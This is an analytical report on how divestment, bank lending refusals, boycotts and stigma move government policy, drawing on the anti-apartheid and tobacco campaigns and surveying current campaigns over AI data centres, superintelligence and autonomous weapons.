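# Indirect pressure campaigns and national AI policy: economic damage, stigma and what AI campaigns could use

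## How indirect pressure is meant to change a government's policy

An indirect pressure campaign is an organised effort to change a government's policy by pressing third parties whose money, goods, custom or consent matter to that government or to an industry it protects. These can be investors, banks, insurers, suppliers, customers, landowners or town councils. The best-known example is the 1980s campaign against apartheid, the system of racial segregation that South Africa's white government enforced. Campaigners have used the same approach against cigarette makers, oil companies, arms manufacturers and an animal-testing company, and recently against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about how these campaigns work when they succeed. Some think they work by costing the target money, while others think they work by making the target disreputable and that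 the money hardly matters.

### From campaigner to government

Campaigners press a third party to act against an industry, and the harm to that industry is meant to push the government to change its policy. The campaign against fossil fuels follows this pattern. In 2012 the climate group 350.org asked universities and other institutions to stop buying shares and bonds in fossil fuel companies immediately and to sell the ones they held within five years. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) reports that the campaigners wanted the companies to leave coal, oil and gas in the ground, and wanted governments to pass laws such as a carbon tax or a ban on further drilling. The route is shorter when the third party is a bank that lends to the government, because the bank can put pressure on the government directly. In 1980 Protestant and Catholic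 churches pledged to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa.

Each link can fail. The third party may decline to act. The target may replace the investor, lender, supplier or customer it has lost, and this substitution cancels the economic damage. The government may wait out the pressure or respond with a backlash, meaning laws or policies that protect the target or punish the campaign.

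Ansar and colleagues think divestment often causes almost no financial hardship, but that conduct and law can change anyway. They call the usual account, in which divestment changes conduct by causing financial hardship, "erroneous".

### Six kinds of pressure

Divestment means selling shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, for moral or political reasons. Corporate withdrawal, which is often confused with divestment, means that a company closes or sells its operations in a country. For example, a pension fund divests when it sells its shares in a carmaker, whereas the carmaker withdraws when it sells its South African plant. Ansar and colleagues, who call withdrawal "disinvestment", judge that most of the money that the anti-apartheid campaign drove out of South Africa left through withdrawal. If they are right, the apartheid case is weaker evidence about share sales than its fame suggests.

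Secondary pressure is meant to make the firms a target relies on stop doing business with it. A bank can refuse a loan, an insurer can cancel a policy, and a supplier can stop delivering. The harm to the target depends on how many other banks, insurers or suppliers would take its business.

A consumer boycott aims to reduce a company's sales, but it can also prompt other customers to buy more out of spite or loyalty. *Consuming Values* (2026), an analysis of shopping after companies took controversial social stances, found that opponents of a stance cut their spending while supporters raised theirs. On average the increase was larger, so the overall effect on revenue was small but positive. These were reactions to companies' own stances, which are not quite the same as reactions to an organised boycott.

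The last kind is local refusal of building permits. A county board is itself a government, but in a campaign about national policy it acts as the third party, because the industry needs its consent to build. No neutral buyer can supply a permit that the board withholds, but the developer can build in another county that grants one.

### Where the money goes when an investor sells

A company receives money for its shares when it issues them, typically at its first offering on a stock exchange. After that, investors trade the shares among themselves. If a university sells $10 million of an oil company's shares, another investor pays the university $10 million, and the oil company pays nothing. In an evidence review for Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal-advocacy organisations, Max Carpendale starts from this point in doubting that divestment does direct harm. If many holders sell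 at once, the share price may drop. The remaining shareholders would then be poorer on paper, and the company would get less for any new shares it issued, but its daily business would go on.

The price drop may not last, because neutral investors, who are indifferent to the campaign, buy what campaigners sell. A share is a claim on future profits, so if campaigners' sales lower its price without changing expected profits, neutral investors will buy it as a bargain until the price recovers. Ansar and colleagues add that a few endowments selling their shares in a very large company may not move the price much in the first place. In the research Carpendale reviews, share sales lower prices for some weeks or months, and economists disagree about whether any effect remains after half a year.

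*Divestment*, a report by Quigley, Bugden and Odgers for the University of Cambridge on its endowment, records the objection that selling shares hands them, and the influence that comes with them, to owners who do not care about the climate. Ansar and colleagues raise the same worry.

Unlike trades in existing shares, loans give money to the company itself, and fewer firms are ready to replace a lender that withdraws. Ansar and colleagues conclude that campaigners could block bank loans more easily than share purchases, citing 2012 figures in which five banks accounted for 40% of the world's syndicated lending (large loans that several banks provide jointly). Quigley and colleagues note that most new finance for fossil fuels comes from bank loans and bonds. A campaign that deters lenders could raise the target's cost of capital, the return a company must offer to raise money from shareholders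 or lenders. But Ansar and colleagues did not expect large companies in the United States, Britain or Japan to run short of finance, because other banks and bond buyers would replace the lost loans. They expected shortages in countries with only a few important lenders, and cancellations of projects that were already barely profitable.

### Economic damage and stigma

A campaign can work through economic damage by raising the target's costs or cutting its funding, supplies or sales. The government then gives way because its own budget suffers, or because the weakened industry stops resisting the change. If a campaign worked this way, financial records should show lasting falls in share prices, more expensive loans or supply shortages before the policy changed. The standard tool for share prices is the event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected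 from the market's movement that day.

Stigma makes association with the target disreputable, so that politicians, partners and staff keep away. Ansar and colleagues draw on research on organisations, which defines a stigma as a label that marks an organisation as having a "fundamental, deep-seated flaw". This is worse than a poor reputation because it lumps the firm in with a condemned group, so even a well-run cigarette company is stigmatised. A firm can also be stigmatised without changing its behaviour. McDonald's was still among the world's most admired companies for its operations when anti-obesity campaigners were vilifying its business model.

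An organisation becomes stigmatised in stages. Outsiders notice what looks like a breach of a norm, hold the organisation responsible and reject its defence. Eventually even people with no stake in the dispute change how they deal with the organisation. Politicians have their own reason to avoid a stigmatised company, since links to it can lose them votes, and Ansar and colleagues report that governments prefer to engage with "clean" firms. Such a company may be shut out of public tenders or unable to get licences.

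If stigma changed the policy, one should instead find new words in public debate, politicians keeping their distance from the target, and restrictive laws even where the target's finances are sound. Stigma may also lead to norm change, a lasting shift in what the public and officials regard as acceptable, which can outlive the campaign and become law.

Ansar and colleagues argue that fossil fuel divestment works mainly through stigma. They expected it to do little direct financial harm, but in almost every past campaign they reviewed, from tobacco to South Africa, campaigners had succeeded in lobbying for restrictive legislation. However, the review covers only nine campaigns. More seriously, as Carpendale points out, it does not separate the campaigns' effect from other influences. Widespread divestment tends to come only when much of the public already agrees with the cause, so it may be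 a symptom of the shift in opinion, and the laws might have passed without it.

Stigma can also wear off. Companies rebrand or expand into other lines of business, and the public may direct its anger at one or two scapegoats and ignore their competitors.

### How the two feed each other

Stigma does financial damage mainly by leading investors to expect a law. Ansar and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who is certain to receive $1,100 in a year and discounts the future at 10%, which makes the claim worth $1,000 today. If the chance of payment falls to 70%, the value falls to $700. A higher discount rate alone would have to reach 57% to cause the same drop, which is far more than any lenders' boycott is likely to achieve.

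Neutral investors care about a carbon tax even if they don't care about the morality of oil. Once a campaign persuades them that a tax is likely, they too hold fewer oil shares and lend to oil companies on worse terms, adding to the damage they were expected to cancel. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) simulates a market in which divestment can spread this way until fossil fuel assets lose their value, provided that investors come to anticipate strong climate policy. A simulation can only show that this is possible. In the model, it happens more easily when investors influence one another quickly and more of them invest by social criteria, and less easily when trading is fast and shares are easy to sell.

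Economic damage can also cause stigma. Carpendale cites a case in which news of a company's bankruptcy led some suppliers to stop sending parts and others to send defective ones. The stigma of bankruptcy then made the company's financial trouble worse.

A company's low valuation does not by itself show whether stigma caused it. In June 2013 the Russian oil company Rosneft pumped slightly more oil than ExxonMobil, yet investors valued it at $88 billion and ExxonMobil at $407 billion. Ansar and colleagues attribute the gap to the stigma of weak corporate governance. Carpendale replies that weak governance is a real defect, and that a sensible investor would value the company less because of it even without any stigma.

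### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the mechanisms apart in a given campaign, and to tell either of them from a coincidence.

1. Was the loss large for the target? The comparison has to be with the target's own sales, borrowing or market value, because campaign totals can mislead. By May 2020, Quigley and colleagues report, 1,195 institutions worth $14.14 trillion together had made full or partial commitments to divest from fossil fuels. Cambridge was on that list for having excluded coal and tar sands, while 2.8% of its endowment fund was still in fossil fuel companies at the end of 2019. The trillions measure the size of the institutions, and the sum they actually sold was far smaller.

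2. Did the loss come before the policy change? A loss that follows a law cannot have caused it. Even an earlier loss is ambiguous, since investors may have seen the law coming. Several American public pension funds began selling tobacco shares in the mid-1990s partly because the Food and Drug Administration had moved towards tighter regulation in 1994, so there the policy drove some of the divestment.

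3. Is there a measure of lost standing? Opinion polls, refused donations, recruitment figures or the wording of parliamentary debates would do. Without something of this kind, stigma turns into a name for whatever the financial figures fail to explain.

4. What else could explain the outcome? Wars, recessions, elections, lawsuits and cheaper alternatives all change policy, and they often arrive in the same years as a campaign.

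### What campaigns on AI want, and who decides

AI campaigners currently ask governments to limit data centres, ban superintelligence and limit military use of AI. Different bodies decide on each demand, which affects who is worth pressing.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on AI data centres, which house the chips that train and run AI models. The halt would last until national safeguards cover safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity prices and the environment (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without such safeguards. The House version would also halt the expansion of existing centres (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez,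 *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Only Congress can pass that bill, but local governments can also set limits. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that counties and municipalities had set most of the limits in force, and that legislators in 14 states had introduced restrictions. New York became the first state to impose a statewide limit in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stops new large data centres for up to a year while the state writes rules on the environment and the power grid (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026).

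The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. After the November midterms, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked the Senate for both the pause and the ban, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which 313 organisations have signed, instead calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus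 that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so.

On military use, the Stop Killer Robots campaign wants new international law to keep the use of force under human control, and a treaty that bans killer robots (*RevCon Press release Sat 21st*). The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement whose member states decide by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to *You cannot hold a machine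 accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because one objecting state can block a treaty under the consensus rule, campaigners must either change the minds of the governments that object or take the treaty to a forum without that rule.

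## South Africa: share sales, bank loans and sanctions against apartheid

The campaign against apartheid used several kinds of indirect pressure at once. Churches and students asked investors to sell shares in companies that operated in South Africa. Activists also pressed banks to stop lending to the country, companies to leave it, and Western governments to impose sanctions. Most of the economic damage came from banks ending their lending, although people remember the share sales best.

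The main events were:

- 1977: Leon Sullivan, a minister on the board of General Motors, wrote the Sullivan Principles, a pledge by American companies not to discriminate by race in their South African operations. Investors later used the pledge to decide which shares to sell.
- 1984: A new constitution gave Indian and mixed-race South Africans their own chambers of parliament and still excluded the Black majority. Protests and strikes spread, and some American banks began to refuse new loans.
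- 1985: The government declared a state of emergency in July. Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, then refused to renew its loans, and other banks followed. In September the government froze repayment of about $14 billion of foreign debt.
- 1986: In October Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act.
- 1984 to 1988: More than half of the American companies in South Africa left.
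- 1990: In February President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader Nelson Mandela. Talks followed, and in 1994 all adults could vote for the first time.

### What universities sold

Student protest made the campaign famous, and at Brown and Yale students built shanty towns on campus. The share sales that followed were small by comparison, according to Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) in *Divesting University Endowments*, a legal and historical study of American universities. They cite a 1988 survey in which only 155 universities, out of thousands, had sold any shares over South Africa. Two-thirds of those had sold only shares in companies that refused to sign the Sullivan Principles, usually a handful of companies. Harvard had reportedly sold its shares in 15 companies by the 1990s, and Yale in 17.

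The University of California seems to have been the only university to make a large and complete sale by 1988. It sold $3.1 billion of assets at an estimated administrative cost of $118 million, and its regents agreed only after the state promised to cover any legal liability. Elsewhere, trustees' legal duties were a common reason for refusing to sell. Yale's holdings in companies with South African operations fell from 21% of its endowment to 3% by 1991, mainly because the companies left the country.

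Universities did not have to publish their holdings, so Schanzenbach and Sitkoff relied on press reports and universities' own statements, and they are more confident in the general picture than in any single figure. They also looked only at universities, not at state and local governments. Coulibaly reports in *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper on the South African economy, that 23 states, 19 counties and 79 cities had adopted economic measures against South Africa by the end of 1988. In 1986 California announced that it would gradually sell $11 billion of holdings in companies with ties to the country. If share sales did financial damage, public funds probably caused more of it than universities did.

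### Whether the campaign moved share prices

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) ran the best-known test of the financial effect in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*. They built a portfolio of nine banks that had lent to South Africa and tracked it around ten legislative events in the campaign for sanctions. If investors thought sanctions would hurt those banks, the portfolio should have done worse than usual when the news came out.

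In a standard event study, the expected return on a given day is α + β × the market's return, where β measures how strongly the shares normally move with the market and α is their average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. For example, if the banks have a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, they should rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. If they rise by only 0.7%, the abnormal return is −0.5%. Bank shares often move by that much for no visible reason, so researchers average the abnormal returns over all the events and test whether the average is larger than chance would produce. For the nine banks, the average reaction was small and statistically insignificant.

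Teoh and colleagues also tested companies that announced they were leaving South Africa and found no discernible effect on their share prices. The shares could have fallen because the companies were giving up profits, or risen because the bad publicity would stop. There was weak evidence that large institutions held more of a company's shares after it left, as one would expect if some funds had been avoiding it. But other investors had evidently been willing to hold those shares at about the same price. The South African markets also showed little reaction, and the Johannesburg stock exchange went on to reach new highs.

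Their explanation is that South Africa was too small a part of these companies' business to matter. If so, the result is less of a defeat for the campaign than it seems, because a bank with little at stake in South Africa lost little by leaving and so was easier to persuade. The test measured harm to the third parties, which campaigners needed only as a way to reach the South African government.

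Investors may also have priced in the sanctions gradually, before any of the ten events, and with only nine banks a modest effect could go undetected. The Johannesburg index is also a poor guide to the health of the economy. It measures share prices in rand, and a falling rand raises the rand earnings of mines that sell gold for dollars. Exchange controls also kept South Africans' savings at home, where there were few investments other than shares.

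The study's main limitation is that it did not test output, jobs or politics. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff cite it as evidence that share sales had no measurable effect on the South African economy and did little to hasten the end of apartheid, but a study of financial markets cannot establish that much.

### The bank loans and the crisis of 1985

South Africa was far more exposed to its lenders than to its foreign shareholders. Coulibaly reports that by 1985 loans made up over 60% of the country's foreign liabilities, compared with an average of 40% since 1970, and that 70% of the loans were due within a year.

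Campaigners did not need to persuade every bank to stop lending. South Africa depended on its lenders renewing their loans as each one matured. If one large bank refused, it could take its money out while the country still had foreign currency, and the other banks then had a reason to leave before the currency ran out. Chase Manhattan's refusal set off a run of this kind. Investors moved their money abroad, the rand collapsed and the government temporarily closed the stock exchange. South Africa did not have enough foreign currency to repay the debts coming due, so in September it froze principal repayments on many of them but kept paying interest.

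In *South Africa* (1990), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for the US Congress, attributed the American banks' refusal to "political pressure". It estimated that at least $10.8 billion left the country between January 1985 and June 1989, of which $3.7 billion was repayment of bank loans and the rest was other debt repayment and capital flight. According to Coulibaly's figures, a net inflow of 2.7% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1984 became an outflow of 3.4% in 1985 and 3.7% in 1986.

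South Africa was short of cash but not insolvent. In an earlier briefing, GAO's *South Africa* (1990), bankers explained this using the prices at which investors traded countries' debt. In December 1989, South African debt sold for about 70 cents on the dollar, compared with 36 for Mexico's and 13 for Argentina's. Investors thought South Africa could eventually repay its debt, but few would lend to it.

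This shortage of new loans slowed growth. A developing economy normally imports more than it exports, using foreign money to pay for machinery. Without new loans, South Africa had to earn more abroad than it spent there to repay the old ones. The government did this by restricting the money supply and slowing the economy, so that people and companies bought fewer imports. From 1985 the economy grew by only about 1.5% a year, more slowly than the population.

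Trade credit made up for part of the lost foreign capital. South African companies could still buy foreign equipment on credit because sellers and export agencies were willing to finance their own exports. But GAO calculated that between June 1986 and June 1989 medium- and long-term trade credit rose by at most $1.1 billion, while debt to foreign banks fell by $2.8 billion and total outflows reached at least $6.5 billion.

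The banks also softened their own action. Under a March 1987 deal, South Africa kept about $13 billion of debt frozen for three more years. The 1986 Act banned new American loans, but a critic quoted by Multinational Monitor (1988) said the deal in effect renewed the old ones without calling it a renewal. Banks could also convert frozen debt into ten-year "exit loans", which had a higher priority for repayment. GAO noted that these loans also appealed to banks because anti-apartheid groups would no longer press a bank that had left the debt talks.

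Bankers had limited leverage. They could not easily seize a country's assets, and South Africa would probably have stopped paying if they had demanded full repayment at once, but they could still refuse to make new loans.

### Gold, unrest and the cost of the loan refusal

Coulibaly made the most direct attempt to measure what this cost the economy. He treated 1985 to 1993 as a period of financial isolation and compared it with the years before and after. The table gives average annual growth rates.

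| Period | Investment | Capital per worker | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1984 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 1985–1993 | −2.6% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 1994–2001 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Output per worker was on average 9.5% lower in the middle period than it would have been if the earlier growth had continued. This comparison does not show how much of the gap the lenders caused.

Coulibaly rejects several other explanations. He argues that trade sanctions did not reduce total trade, since exports and imports kept growing. A general slowdown doesn't fit either, because output per person in other middle-income countries grew faster after 1985 than before. He also doubts that unrest was the cause, since measures of political risk were higher just before the crisis than on average during it.

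Coulibaly does not discuss gold, South Africa's main export. Its price averaged more than $600 an ounce in 1980 and a little over $300 in 1985. Other middle-income countries are a poor comparison because few of them depended on gold. The high price also inflates the baseline. Output per worker rose by 7% in 1980 alone, which raises the growth rate he projects forward and so exaggerates the later loss.

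But the gold price cannot explain the timing of the steepest fall in investment. Investment fell by about 8% between 1981 and 1984, before the banks left, and a weaker gold price probably contributed to that. It fell by another 28% between 1984 and 1987, even though gold was recovering for most of that time and averaged over $400 an ounce in 1987. A sudden loss of foreign credit fits the second fall much better.

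Coulibaly's theoretical model also suggests a smaller effect than his table. He simulated an economy like South Africa's that suddenly could not borrow and had to send money abroad for eight years. In his main version, isolation cut growth in output per worker by 0.33 percentage points a year. The actual drop was 1.4 points, so isolation would explain roughly a quarter of it. But the estimate ranges from 0.11 to 2.92 points depending on the share of output that goes to capital in the model. The loan refusal damaged the economy, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

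It is also unclear how much campaigners contributed to the lenders' refusal. GAO's 1990 reports attribute the cut-off to political pressure, but GAO's *U S Sanctions Against South Africa* attributes the fall in lending to perceived instability, a weak economy and the 1985 debt freeze itself. These explanations overlap. In July 1985 a banker in New York could see churches threatening to withdraw deposits, which made the loans embarrassing, and police fighting crowds in the townships, which made them look risky. If protests inside South Africa frightened the lenders, the Black South Africans who organised them deserve much of the credit that foreign campaigners receive. Coulibaly leaves this out by treating the crisis as something the outside world imposed.

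### Companies that left and trade that continued

Between 350 and 400 American companies had direct investments in South Africa in January 1984. By mid-1988 only 136 remained. Shareholders seem to have had some influence on which companies left. Companies with more institutional shareholders were more likely to adopt fair employment programmes for their Black workers, and also more likely to leave, according to *South African Disinvestment*, a 1988 study. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with large investors pressing managers directly, without moving the share price.

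When a company leaves a country, its factories stay behind. In *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa*, a critical assessment written while the sanctions were in force, the Heritage Foundation complained that American owners were selling plants to South African businessmen at very low prices. The economist Thomas Hazlett, quoted in Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?*, estimated that the buyers gained $5 billion to $10 billion between 1984 and 1989. The economists Lowenberg and Kaempfer found that the companies that left had scored best on social responsibility, according to a summary by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER). On this evidence, corporate withdrawal let some white-owned businesses buy plants cheaply and took decent employers away from Black workers.

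The government had also protected its foreign currency reserves. In September 1985 it created a second exchange rate, the financial rand, for foreigners moving capital. A departing company had to take its money out at this rate, which was worse than the ordinary one, in effect by selling its rand to another foreigner who wanted to invest. These sales drained little from the reserves, though withdrawal still discouraged new investment and deprived the country of foreign technology.

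Trade sanctions did modest harm. GAO's *South Africa* (1988) estimated that American sanctions had cut exports by $417 million since 1986, far less than the billions that lenders and investors withdrew. The sanctions were also easy to avoid. Coulibaly notes that Americans could still buy lobster tails from South African waters if they were processed on another country's ship.

Hazlett argues that sanctions failed, since the economy grew faster after Europe and the United States imposed them in the autumn of 1986. This is compatible with Coulibaly's result, because Coulibaly measures from 1985, when the banks left, and investment had already collapsed by late 1986. Hazlett's point is evidence against the governments' sanctions but has little bearing on the loans.

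### Whether the campuses produced the 1986 Act

Defenders of the share sales can accept all this and still argue that the sales worked by influencing Congress. The Act banned new American loans and investment. It also banned imports of South African coal, steel, textiles, uranium and farm products, and exports of oil, arms and some computers. If campus share sales brought the Act about, they had a large political effect even though they had no financial effect.

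The order of events gives this limited support. Columbia planned in October 1985 to sell its shares in 26 companies, and California's regents voted for share sales in July 1986, three months before the Act. But Reagan had already banned new loans to the South African government by executive order in September 1985, when Congress was threatening to go further. The survey that found 155 universities had sold shares dates from 1988, so some of those sales may have come after the Act.

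Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that Congress, not university leaders, was the "primary driver". In their account, the Act led companies to leave, which shrank university holdings. This probably overstates the Act's effect on companies, since 46 American firms had already left in 1984 and 1985. Their conclusion is more convincing about the universities, most of which sold too little to force anyone to act.

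Still, student protests, such as shanty towns built on campus, could appear on the evening news even when the university refused to sell its shares. The protests coincided with months of arrests outside the South African embassy in Washington and with television pictures of police violence in the townships. All of these probably made apartheid harder for members of Congress to ignore, but the evidence is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

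The political scientist Audie Klotz argues that the Act resulted from a change in norms. In her account, racial equality had become an international standard, and activists made it a test of American policy by connecting apartheid with the civil rights struggle at home. This changed how legislators understood American interests. The main evidence for her view is that Congress, including many Republicans, overruled a popular president even though the strategic reasons for supporting South Africa remained. The Cold War continued, and the United States still wanted the country's minerals and its opposition to Soviet allies in southern Africa.

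Coulibaly, citing earlier work on the sanctions, reports that protectionist lobbies in the United States influenced which South African goods the law covered. Their lobbying can explain why the law covered coal and textiles, though norms can explain why Congress wanted a law at all.

### Why the government negotiated

De Klerk legalised the ANC more than three years after Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concludes that sanctions probably played a very small role in ending apartheid. His main reasons are that their economic effect was limited and that the political change came so long afterwards. He accepts that nobody can rule them out as a cause, since they came first, but he thinks their main effect was probably psychological.

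The collapse of communism is the leading alternative explanation for the end of apartheid. The ANC was allied with the South African Communist Party and had Soviet backing, and white governments had long presented majority rule as a route to communism. Hazlett argues that the Soviet collapse removed this danger and made reform possible. The timing fits, since the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989 and de Klerk announced his reforms in February 1990. Hazlett and the Heritage Foundation also see earlier signs of a backlash against outside pressure, including gains for the ruling National Party in the 1987 election.

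Levy's argument is strong for trade sanctions. It is weaker if one counts the banks' refusal to lend, which began before the Act and did more harm. A long delay is also easier to explain if the cause was a shortage of capital, because the economy falls a little further behind each year without new investment.

However, the threat of an immediate debt crisis cannot explain why the government moved in 1990. In October 1989 the banks had agreed a third repayment schedule, which GAO judged particularly favourable to South Africa. American church groups had asked for a one-year deal with $1.6 billion of repayments, to keep pressure on the new president, F. W. de Klerk. The banks settled for $1.5 billion over three and a half years, so they eased the pressure four months before de Klerk acted. But they offered no new long-term money, and bankers told GAO that they were waiting to see what political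 changes came. That gave the government a financial reason to reform, but it doesn't show that this reason was decisive.

People who took part disagree with Levy about the size of the effect. When *Time* magazine asked Mandela in 1993 whether sanctions had helped speed the end of apartheid, he answered "Oh, there is no doubt", according to WHYY's *Mandela's South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*. A campaigner who had worked for sanctions since 1966 was more cautious in an article on South African History Online, calling them neither swift nor overwhelmingly effective but still important. Both had long supported sanctions, so neither is impartial.

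The psychological effect Levy describes is close to what campaigners mean by stigma. White South Africans lost access to international sport as well as loans, and the exclusions extended even to technical institutions. Nedbank, a South African bank, joined the main American system for dollar payments in 1984 and had to leave in 1986. South Africa kept making dollar payments through other countries' banks, so the expulsion was mostly a humiliation.

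The best sign that isolation mattered to ordinary white voters is a referendum held after the talks had started. In March 1992 de Klerk asked them whether he should continue the talks, and about 69% voted yes. His side had warned that a no vote would bring back sanctions and the sports boycott. Voters were weighing the combined loss of trade, credit and international rugby against majority rule, so we can't tell from the result which loss they minded most.

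## Tobacco: divestment, lawsuits and the industry's loss of standing

Tobacco is weak evidence that divestment works, though campaigners often cite it as proof because investors sold cigarette makers' shares in protest and governments taxed, regulated and sued the industry. The medical evidence against smoking and the first restrictive laws came well before the share sales. The sales were also small, and tobacco shares went on to beat the market.

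### Who sold tobacco shares

Health organisations sold first. In the 1980s the American Public Health Association, the American Cancer Society and the World Health Organization (WHO) decided that tobacco holdings contradicted their purpose. In May 1990 Harvard's president, Derek Bok, announced that the university had sold nearly $58 million of tobacco investments because of the dangers of smoking and the companies' marketing to teenagers and in poor countries. Several state pension funds followed in the mid-1990s. Massachusetts passed a law requiring its pension fund to sell all its tobacco holdings and never buy more.

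Ansar and colleagues see the same three waves of divestment in the South African campaign. Organisations with a moral or professional stake in the issue, such as churches or doctors' groups, sell first. Famous universities and some cities follow, then large pension funds and foreign investors. Ansar and colleagues treat the sales by famous universities as a tipping point, and in 2013 they thought the fossil fuel campaign was just reaching it.

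The tobacco campaign went through all three waves and still persuaded few investors. By 2013 only about 80 organisations had sold substantial tobacco holdings, out of more than 1,000 that could have. They had sold about $5 billion of shares, while the ten largest tobacco companies were worth about $500 billion. The comparison is rough because the $5 billion is based on prices on the day of sale, and most of the shares would have been worth much more by 2013. Even so, the campaign led investors to sell only a small part of the industry's shares.

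The campaign revived after 2010, when Bronwyn King, an Australian cancer doctor, discovered that her retirement fund owned tobacco shares. She founded Tobacco Free Portfolios, which asks pension funds, banks and insurers to stop investing in the industry. The French insurer Axa announced in 2016 that it would stop, and the British insurer Aviva began selling in 2017, according to BloombergQuint's *Investors Lose a Major Justification for Holding Tobacco Stocks*. France's pension reserve fund also sold, but it said in Institutional Investor's *Why FRR Is Stubbing Out Its Tobacco Habit* that very few investors had done the same. Tobacco Free Portfolios' *TFP Toolkit* (2022) describes action on the industry's financial support as "crucial and to date elusive".

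### Why the shares did well

Cigarette makers stayed profitable because smokers are addicted and kept buying when prices rose. The companies sold fewer cigarettes in rich countries, but they raised prices there by more than the increase in tax and expanded in poorer countries. Their cash flows grew strongly after 1995, while the pension funds were divesting.

Some economists think the shunning itself also raised returns. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, studied 193 American companies that made alcohol or tobacco or ran gambling businesses, which investors call "sin stocks". They expected public institutions such as pension funds and universities to avoid these shares, because outsiders can see what they own and complain. To test this, they estimated an equation of the form

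ownership = a + b × sin + c × (other characteristics),

where ownership is the fraction of a company's shares that institutions hold, and "sin" is 1 for a sin stock and 0 for any other. The other characteristics include the company's size, its share price and how much the price fluctuates. The equation also allows for differences between industries, so that the comparison is mainly with similar businesses such as food, soft drinks and hotels. The coefficient b then measures how much less institutions own of a company because it is sinful.

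Between 1980 and 2006, institutions owned about 23% of sin stocks and 28% of comparable companies. Banks, insurers, pension funds and universities accounted for most of the gap, while mutual funds and hedge funds held about as much as neutral investors would. The gap is only just statistically significant in most versions of the test.

If fewer investors are willing to hold a share, each of them has to hold more of it and bear more of its risk. They will accept that only at a lower price, which gives them a higher return afterwards. In a standard formula, a share's price is its next dividend divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors demand and g is the growth rate of dividends. With a dividend of $1, a demanded return of 12% and growth of 4%, the share is worth $12.50. If investors demand 14%, it is worth $10, or 20% less.

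Hong and Kacperczyk found differences of about this size. Relative to earnings or assets, sin stocks sold for 15–20% less than comparable shares. From 1965 to 2006 they returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than comparable shares, or roughly 3 points a year, after adjusting for the overall market, company size, valuation and recent price movements. The sin companies also relied more on debt, which suggests they partly replaced shareholders with lenders, who are harder for the public to identify.

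On this account, a boycott that raises a company's cost of capital also rewards the neutral investors who ignore it, so tobacco shares could have performed well even if the boycott did some economic damage. The damage should show up earlier, while investors are turning against the industry. Hong and Kacperczyk found that tobacco shares trailed the market by about 3% a year between 1947 and 1965, or roughly 40% in total, as the public learned that smoking causes cancer. But investors may have been expecting fewer smokers and more lawsuits rather than shunning the shares, and Hong and Kacperczyk acknowledge that their choice of dates is somewhat arbitrary. In any case, the underperformance ended about 15 years before health organisations began to sell.

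The later campaign had no clear effect on share ownership. The ownership gap between sin stocks (tobacco, alcohol and gambling) and other shares was about as large in 2000–2006 as in 1980–1984, although it was smaller in between. Because these figures combine the three industries, they might not show a fall in tobacco holdings alone.

### The dispute over the extra return

Other researchers doubt that shunning explains the high returns. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, confirmed that American sin stocks had beaten the market since 1963, by 0.47 percentage points a month after allowing for market risk. Sin companies are usually profitable and cautious about expanding, and both traits tend to go with higher returns. After Blitz and Fabozzi allowed for this, the extra return became statistically indistinguishable from zero in the United States and vanished in Europe too.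 Swedroe, in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, reports a similar test by Richey, in which the extra return fell from 2.9% a year to 0.1%.

Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021) defended the original finding in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*. They studied only alcohol, tobacco and gambling, while Blitz and Fabozzi had added weapons makers and, for their longest American series, left out gambling. Han and colleagues extended the data to 2018 and found an extra return of 0.43 percentage points a month after controlling for seven factors. The extra return was larger in the last ten years, when more investors were screening out such shares. Luo and Balvers (2017) also found, in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, that neither the risk of lawsuits nor neglect by analysts explained the extra return.

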